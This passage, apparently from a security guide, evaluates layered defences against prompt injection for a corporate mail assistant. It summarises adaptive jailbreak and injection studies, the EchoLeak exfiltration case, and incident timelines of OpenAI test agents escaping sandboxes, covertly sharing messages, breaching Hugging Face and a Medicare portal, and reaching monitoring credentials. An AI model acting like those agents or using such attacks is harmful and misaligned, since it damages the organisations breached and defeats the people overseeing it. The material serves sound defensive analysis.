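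They should also log which model answers each request. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name in the log.

Measuring the joint miss rate takes a large sample, because joint misses are rare when a stack works well. Yang's five layers all missed a harmful action in only two of 560 cases, too few for a precise estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 attacks with no joint misses.

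The most useful pairs to test are among those Yang lists as unmeasured. His deterministic layer searched for patterns in text, so its results may not carry over to a gate that checks permissions and the origin of data, and his study included no human reviewers. If a permission gate and a guard model were still worth nearly two independent layers on real mail, even when attackers wrote emails to defeat both, that would be strong evidence for combining them. If their combined value fell towards its minimum, the company would be better off improving the stronger of the two.

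## Do the layers hold against an attacker who knows them?

Yang tested rules and judges without rewriting the actions that failed. A real attacker whose first email fails can reword it and try again. An adaptive evaluation imitates this by letting the attacker tailor attacks to the defences in place.

### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

Suppose the mail assistant's input classifier catches 495 of 500 published injections in the company's test. Its developer probably trained it on very similar texts, so the score mostly measures how well it recognises public attacks.

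Write $S(x)$ for the probability that the text $x$ succeeds against the whole application. A test on a fixed list $L$ measures the average of $S$ over that list, but an attacker needs only the best text in $X$, the much larger set of everything they could write. Since $X$ includes the list,

$$\max_{x \in X} S(x) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x \in L} S(x),$$

and the fixed test gives no indication of how large the gap is. An adaptive evaluation searches for the left-hand side. It may miss the best attack, so an attack that fails proves less than one that succeeds.

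The result depends heavily on how strong the attacker is, so an evaluation has to specify at least four things. The table gives an easy and a demanding version of each for the mail assistant.

| What to specify | Easy version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker knows only that the company uses an assistant | The attacker knows every filter and rule, and sees the classifier's scores |
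| Attempts | One email | Thousands of emails, each an improvement on the last |
| Goal | Make the assistant print a set phrase | Get a confidential document to an outside address |
| Measure of success | A language model judges the reply | Code checks whether the document arrived |

An attacker's success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for indirect injections against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A buyer who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed within a hundred attempts 99% of the time, so some cases are evidently much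 harder to attack than others.

Evaluators have to measure success carefully because a model that judges the results can itself be fooled. They also have to count completed tasks. Narisetty and colleagues would add the number of approval requests and the extra computation.

### Twelve defences before and after

In the best-known adaptive evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

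| Family | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case in the test |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
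| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks. Secret checks run a hidden test on the model and rely on the attacker not knowing what the test is. With a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

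The researchers used four kinds of adversary. The first calculates from the model's internals which changes to a text would help the attack, so it needs complete access to the model. The second is a language model that learns to write attacks from the scores of its earlier ones. The third is an automated search that keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On a selection of the same challenges, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

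The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each and mostly kept the tests from the original papers. They also helped the attacker considerably by giving the search each filter's confidence score, which a stranger who emails the mail assistant would not see. "All of them" means that at least one of hundreds of people succeeded at each challenge. The experiment shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary criminal would.

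Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, which is a serious result for anyone who stacks them. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a broader defence.

### An outside limit put to the same kind of test

None of the 12 defences uses fixed rules outside the model to limit its actions. Designers of such limits had mostly tested them against fixed attacks, the same method that had made the filters look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test on one of them, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and can loosen them during the task. The researchers tried to get that model to authorise the harmful call.

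The study used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and was run three times. On average, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. Progent's developers had run their own adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one may just be a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. One of their three groups of tasks couldn't show any difference, because no attack in it succeeded even without Progent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on external limits of this kind. They describe the result as a single small-scale data point.

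Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

### Filters and outside limits against one attacker

A fair comparison needs the same attacker, tasks and models for both kinds of defence, which *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides. Two of the researchers also developed PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, so the paper comes close to a reply from a defence's developers. Ma, Li and colleagues don't dispute the earlier result and call it a valuable worst-case test. They object that people helped to produce many of the attacks, so others can't easily repeat the test on a new defence.

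Their own attacker is weaker and needs fewer resources. It places hostile text where the agent will read it and has a language model improve the text over six rounds. It learns only how often the text worked and doesn't know which defence is in place. The table shows results for two models, one older and one newer. DRIFT plans the permitted calls in advance but also has a model judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted content.

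| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: fixed attack succeeds | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack succeeds | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: adaptive attack succeeds | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 2.8% | 50.9% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 4.6% | 71.9% |
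| Progent (outside limit) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| DRIFT (outside limit) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| ROPE (outside limit) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL (outside limit) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

The completed tasks are from runs without an attack. The adaptive rate is sometimes the lower of the two because Ma and colleagues didn't let their attacker reuse an existing text. A real attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the higher rate is the one to plan for.

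On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker got past each of these filters at least 15% of the time, while none of the outside limits let through more than 8.2% of either the fixed or the adaptive attack. PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed attack but failed in more than a quarter of cases against the adaptive one. The agent also completed far fewer tasks with PIGuard than with Progent, because PIGuard deleted harmless text that the agent needed. This counts against the usual claim by advocates of filters that filters preserve more of an agent's usefulness.

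CaMeL stopped every attack when run with GPT-4o-mini, but it completed only 26.3% of tasks. Its developers reported a loss of seven points with a much stronger model. GPT-4o-mini probably writes worse programs for CaMeL to run, which would explain part of the difference.

The gap is narrower with the newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, where the adaptive attack succeeded in about 20 of 389 cases against PIGuard and 6 against Progent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the outside limits mean little. Caution is also warranted because in 2020, as Ma and colleagues recall, researchers broke 13 defences for image classifiers that had already passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

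#### When the user leaves the action open

The filters did worst when the user left decisions to the content the agent read. If the user wants the agent to act on that content, hostile text doesn't have to look like an intrusion. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that specify everything, those that name the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, and those that leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 17%, 31% and 54% of cases respectively.

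Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly avoided this pattern. On the three main models, the attack succeeded against them in at most 11% of cases in every group. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, however, it got past Progent in 5 of 24 open-ended cases. The supplier's new order form is an open-ended request, and it remains the hardest case for both kinds of defence.

#### Results in other settings

On a second set of tasks, covering software projects, shopping and everyday errands, agents protected by Progent completed under 7% of tasks, compared with 37% to 47% for undefended agents. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on these tasks because they would have needed to write extensive policies first. ROPE preserved most of the agents' usefulness, though four of the study's six researchers also developed ROPE.

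Outside limits are harder to write for agents that do everything through a command line, because a rule that permits this one tool permits almost anything. The mail assistant has separate tools for searching and sending, so a gate can treat them differently. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on command-line agents with 56 prepared attack scenarios. Guard models gave limited protection, with about 44% of attacks still getting through on a selection of cases where attacks often succeeded. Stronger instructions in the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but reduced usefulness by an amount that varied between models. An attacker who adapted to those instructions might do better, as the results against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching suggest.

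A filter in ordinary code can also work well if it has a narrow job. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all leaked every secret. When application code checked each response, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, testers know exactly which secrets they have planted, and nobody can list every confidential sentence in the mail assistant's documents. In *Gandalf the Red*, players got past a simple check of this general kind.

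#### The routes that remain

An attacker who can't get past the gate will look for a way around it. Narisetty and colleagues list several that exist even if the gate works perfectly:

- The labels can be wrong from the start. If the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the application treats it as the user's own words.
- Some tasks have to act on untrusted content. Designers usually ask the user to approve these, so the attacker tries to persuade the user instead.
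- A gate on actions does nothing about a false summary.
- An attack may need only actions that the rules already allow.

They haven't yet tested the last of these. Against the mail assistant, such an attacker might first get an address into the supplier register and then ask for documents that suppliers normally receive. A fair test of the gate would include attempts to corrupt the register.

### EchoLeak: three layers and one email

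When skilled researchers studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single email got past all three relevant layers of defence. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), named after this 2025 flaw, reconstructs the case from public sources.

| Layer | Function | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier on incoming text | Preventive | Block emails that contain instructions for Copilot |
| Removal of outside links from answers | Preventive | Keep data from leaving inside a web address |
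| A content security policy in the user's browser | Preventive | Load images only from permitted addresses |

The classifier was probabilistic, but the other two layers were rules outside the model, so EchoLeak also shows that outside limits can fail. Such rules are a strong defence only if they cover every route, and these did not. Once an attacker finds a case the rules overlook, the attack works on every attempt until somebody changes them.

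Reddy and Gujral describe no detective or responsive control that would have caught the leak, although Microsoft may have had some that it didn't publish. The victim would have seen nothing suspicious in Copilot's answer.

They also assess which measures would have stopped the data from leaving automatically. Their candidates are a stricter list of permitted addresses, a proxy that serves only approved images, and human approval for any use of outside content. They judge that neither marking the email as untrusted nor monitoring outgoing traffic would have been enough. They ran no experiments, so these conclusions rest on reasoning from the published facts.

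Their assessment of separating content by origin is inconsistent. They list it in a table as failing at the last step, but argue in the text that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument in the text seems right, provided that code enforces the separation before anything reaches the prompt, because the hostile email and the confidential documents would then never have been together there. The same rule would also stop the mail assistant from using internal documents to answer a supplier.

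Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and completed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw became public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content. That corrects this flaw, but the team that found it later found three similar ones, which suggests that the general weakness remained.

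### Which layer stopped the attack?

A company can't tell from a single success rate which part of its defence is working. Suppose two mail assistants each receive 1,000 hostile emails, and each leaks a document 20 times. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) proposes sorting the outcomes into four classes. The table applies these classes to invented figures.

| Class | What happened | First assistant | Second assistant |
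|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model did not carry out any of the attack | 970 | 200 |
| B | The model began the attack and then stopped by itself | 5 | 30 |
| C | The model went through with it, but an outer layer blocked it | 5 | 750 |
| D | The attack succeeded | 20 | 20 |

Both have a success rate of 2%. But in the first assistant, the outer layers faced 25 complete attempts and stopped only 5. In the second, they stopped 750 of 770. The share that the outer layers stop, once the model has given in, is

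$$\frac{C}{C+D},$$

or 20% for the first assistant and 97% for the second. If an attacker found a text that always persuaded the model, and the outer layers did as well as before, the first assistant would leak about 800 documents and the second about 26. The first company should work on its gate, and the second would gain more from a better model or filter.

Han calls the class A rate the semantic refusal rate, and the combined rate for classes B, C and D the semantic breach rate. The class C rate is the interception rate, and the class D rate is the penetration rate, which is the usual attack success rate. A program between the agent and the model records everything that passes between them, and neither the agent nor the attacker can alter the record. A separate agent then judges the record to assign the classes.

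This method would clarify some published results. In AutoDojo, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence added to that model started with a nearly perfect score. The Progent study has the same problem with the tasks on which no attack ever succeeded. In one of them, the agent read the injection and simply answered the user's question, but someone who looked only at the defended runs would credit Progent with stopping the attack.

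Han tested the method in 1,000 cases across three agent programs and five models. The attacks were meant to produce all four outcomes, so the rates don't estimate how secure any product is. A follow-up paper, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), used the same classes to test labels that warn the model about a message's origin. Strong labels cut the semantic breach rate by 56 to 61 percentage points, but they helped less when the attacker forged the apparent origin. The agent's memory had a larger effect than the labels. Records of earlier successes made the model more likely to go along with the attack, and records of failures made it less likely.

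Two rounds of automated judging agreed on 92.4% of the 1,200 cases in the follow-up's main experiment, and people judged the rest. A company that logs the gate's decisions directly would need a judge mainly to separate class A from class B.

Class A is too broad for some purposes, because in Han's first paper it includes both models that recognise the attack and models that simply continue the user's task. The difference matters because Nguyen and colleagues found explicit refusals in at most 1% of attacks on any of their 19 models. Most of the failed attacks failed for some other reason. Class C also doesn't identify which of several outer layers blocked the attack. For the mail assistant, the test log should therefore record whether the model read the hostile email, whether it refused or ignored it, and the outcome at the gate, the list of permitted destinations and the outgoing queue.

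## Do detection and response act in time, and with tolerable false alarms?

Once an email has got past the preventive layers, as it did in EchoLeak, the loss depends on how soon a person or an automated control stops the application. Agents leave little time for this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. If staff take half an hour to look at an alert, agents working at that pace will have taken about 80 more actions.

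The delay has four parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful action until an alert that leads to it. Attribution means working out which system is responsible, containment means stopping it, and notification means telling the people affected so that they can protect themselves. The parts can overlap. To prevent a loss, the response has to satisfy

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{contain}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

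where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until nobody can undo the damage, and $t_{\text{decide}}$ includes however much attribution the responders want before they act. Holding the mail assistant's outgoing messages for ten minutes raises $t_{\text{harm}}$ to ten minutes. That is plenty for code but too short for an analyst who opens the alert after half an hour.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents in this case were the attackers, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The case is therefore not typical, but OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives an unusually detailed public timeline. Times are in UTC.

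| Date | What happened | How the controls did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop | Detection worked, but nobody contained the activity |
| 5 July | Agents have overloaded a server that supplies software packages. A new alert leads staff to signs of a takeover, and they take the server offline and revoke credentials | Detection and containment worked |
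| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt server, and agents soon reach the internet | The repair was incomplete |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI system | Hugging Face's own detection worked |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Detection worked, eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face |
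| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment | Attribution took about a day from the alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notification was quick once OpenAI knew |

The first serious failure came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when responders correctly identified the source of an alert but decided to let the run continue. Knowing the source may have made the activity look acceptable, because an evaluation of hacking is supposed to contain hacking. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) interprets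 the case the same way, and the 27 June decision supports that interpretation.

The responders contained the 5 July problem the same day but repaired only part of it. They blocked the flaws they had found in the package server, but the leaders of detection and response did not yet understand that agents in separate runs had been using the server to share what they learned. When the evaluations restarted, other agents found another way out, and by 00:06 on 8 July they were on the internet.

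The alert of 19 July did not stop the agents immediately either. Over the next four hours and 45 minutes, they took control of a host machine, read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with the alerts. That is a reason to store those credentials separately from everything the tool monitors. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down the last copy it found of the model family involved.

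Attribution depended partly on luck. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Without that exchange, the two companies might have gone on investigating the same attack separately.

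Hugging Face did better at detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so between two and five days after the first breach. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. Detection came early enough to limit the consequences but too late to keep the agents from copying private code.

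OpenAI has since restricted its test systems' routes to the internet, added decoys, and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying this incident, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. Outsiders did not check the response either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the 19 July alert and everything after it.

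### The Medicare portal

The second case involved less damage and much longer delays. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The data contained no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

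OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, while it was reviewing old runs because of Hugging Face. It told the Australian government a month after that, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began to test the claim after a weekend had passed, and confirmed the flaw five days after the email. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

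Attribution took no extra time, because the evidence was in the agent's own logs. By August OpenAI had nothing left to stop, but the portal still had the flaw. It stayed exposed for a month while OpenAI knew about the flaw and the people who could repair it did not. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says the company wanted more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that without the email, Services Australia might never have discovered the breach.

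OpenAI now promises to notify victims immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It also monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae reports that Kwon credited this alarm with helping OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Searching for past incidents costs far more than detecting them with an alarm as they happen. OpenAI said in the autumn that its review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. By then, it had informed over 100 organisations of incidents.

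Slow notification is not peculiar to AI companies. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an audit of 165 data breaches at Services Australia found that the agency had reported 117 of them to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after it became aware of them. (Those reports went to a regulator, so the comparison with OpenAI's email is loose.)

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. One is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The findings behind it remained unpublished. Infobae goes further and writes that companies will have to report such incidents at once. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have removed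 most of the 30 days before notification, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before detection.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First breach to the discovery that exposed it, at OpenAI | 8 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to attribution | About a day | None |
| Discovery to first containment | Within about a day | Nothing left to stop |
| Attribution to telling the victim | The same day | 30 days, and almost 36 hours more before anyone read the email |

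These are measured times, but they come from two incidents with one company's unreleased models, so they don't establish how long a company typically needs to catch a hijacked mail assistant. A supplier who quotes a typical figure should be able to say how many incidents or trials it comes from.

A company can measure its detection and response times by planting harmless test attacks and recording when the alert fires, when a person opens it and when the assistant stops. Some tests should run at night and at weekends, because an attacker can choose the hour. For the same reason, the slowest result matters more than the average.

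### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

A detector has to find a few hostile emails among a great many harmless ones. Suppose a large company's mail assistant processes 100,000 emails a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. It will produce on average

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ true alerts} \quad\text{and}\quad 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

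So fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, a day's alerts take 84 hours, which is more than ten people can work in a day. A company that can't spare ten people will check only some of the alerts, or check each for only a few seconds. Either way, the supplier's advertised 95% is no longer the share of attacks the company stops.

Raising the catch rate hardly changes the workload. Catching every attack would add one real alert every two days and leave the thousand false alarms unchanged. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 of them. The detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless email in 10,500 if half of the alerts were to be real.

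#### Waiting for a second signal

The company could instead alert an analyst only if the assistant also tries to send data outside the company after reading a flagged email. Suppose it does so after 80% of the malicious emails that the detector flags, and after 2% of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented.) The count becomes

$$9.5 \times 0.80 = 7.6 \text{ true alerts} \quad\text{and}\quad 1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20 \text{ false ones.}$$

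More than a quarter of the alerts are now real, and one analyst can check them all in under two and a half hours. However, about two attacks a day that the detector flags no longer reach the analyst. Some will be failed attempts, but others may work without sending anything, such as an email that puts false payment details into a summary. The company should therefore keep the single-signal alerts in the log and have someone sample them, or use a different second signal for that kind of attack, such as a change to bank details.

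The 2% is the least reliable figure in the calculation. A real supplier who asks for specifications may well trigger the detector, and the assistant will then try to send something outside the company because the user wants it to. If 20% of the wrongly flagged emails lead to an outgoing message, 200 false alarms remain and fewer than 4% of the alerts are real. The second signal helps most when harmless mail rarely produces both signals, so a transfer to an address that nobody in the company has used before would be a better second signal than a transfer to any address.

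A second signal comes later than the first, in this case just before the data leaves, so the method relies on the delay on outgoing mail.

### Five filters at 1% each

False alarms add up differently in layers that block. If any one of five filters can stop a request, and each wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests independently of the others, the share of harmless requests stopped is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

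If five independent filters each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse about 4.9%, or 4,900 of 100,000 harmless requests a day. If all five made the same mistakes, they would refuse only 1%. Most stacks should fall between these rates, but interactions between layers can make the result worse, as in the seven-layer stack that refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. To keep the total to 1%, each of five independent filters would have to stay near 0.2%.

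False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because each task needs several checks. If an assistant makes 20 tool calls per task, and each call has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, 18% of its tasks will include at least one wrong refusal.

Requiring two of the five filters to agree would reduce wrongful refusals from 4.9% to about 0.1%. It would also let through any attack that only one filter recognises, so a company has to measure how many such attacks there are. A fixed prohibition, such as the action gate's rule on confidential attachments, should still block on its own.

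Filters can also delay defenders. The Stack reports that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, the models' safeguards misclassified the investigators as attackers. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use a language model for investigations should test it on real attack logs before an incident.

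### Code or a person

People made the serious mistake on 27 June even though they had time to investigate. Code would have stopped the run only if someone had written a rule for that kind of activity, and such a rule would probably also have stopped many legitimate hacking evaluations. Code is fast and doesn't get tired, but it can tell an unusual job from a hostile one only if they differ in something it measures.

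Whether to let code suspend a session by itself depends on how often its alerts are real. If a share $p$ of them are, and each real one prevents a loss $H$ while each false one costs $C$ in interrupted work, automatic suspension is worthwhile when

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With the detector alone, suspension is justified only if an average attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless interruption. With the second signal, in the more favourable example, the threshold falls to about 2.6 times. The harm from a leaked price list easily exceeds the lower threshold and quite possibly the higher one. The calculation assumes that suspension comes in time, but people are bad at acting in time.

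OpenAI's new procedure combines the two. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning signal, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way for code to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. On 27 June, the activity continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have called for a pause because the alert was real, provided that someone had classed it as severe enough.

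Thirty minutes is too long for the mail assistant, so code should suspend the session first, as on the response ladder, and a person should decide only whether to restore it. If the code suspends a legitimate session, an employee loses some time. The person might restore a hijacked session because the explanation sounds plausible, and having a second person review restorations would make that less likely.

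### Shutdowns that an attacker triggers

Anyone who can trigger an automatic shutdown can use it to deny service to legitimate users. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have had this problem for years, because a stranger can lock out the owner by deliberately entering wrong ones. With the mail assistant, an attacker could send two hundred employees an obvious injection, intending the detector to catch it. If every flagged email suspends its reader's session, two hundred people lose their assistant. If the response ladder closes all outgoing mail when the same attack appears in several mailboxes, one mailing could stop the whole company's replies.

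Most of this can be remedied by treating incoming text differently from the assistant's actions. An email that merely looks hostile should be quarantined, so that its recipient loses only that email. Code should suspend a session only when the assistant has done something suspicious, such as trying to send a document to an unknown address. To cause suspensions, an attacker would then have to influence the model separately for each employee. A person should approve measures that affect everyone before they take effect, unless data is already leaving.

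An attacker can also hide a well-crafted malicious email in a flood of crude ones. If the attacker sends a thousand crude emails, the detector will correctly flag about 950, giving analysts twice as many alerts as usual on the day of the real attack. Grouping identical messages into one alert removes most of the extra work. An attacker can vary the wording, but the emails may still share a destination address or requested action that analysts can group them by. Investigators at Hugging Face faced a similar problem and used their analysis agents to separate real damage from decoy activity, according to SecurityBrief UK.

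Some companies will want to limit how many sessions code may suspend in an hour. A plain limit is dangerous, because an attacker can trigger enough suspensions to reach it and then send the email that carries the real attack. It is safer to let the assistant keep summarising for everyone once the limit is reached, but hold all its outgoing messages until an analyst has reviewed them. An attacker could still delay replies for most of a day, which would be a serious problem for a company that takes urgent orders by email.
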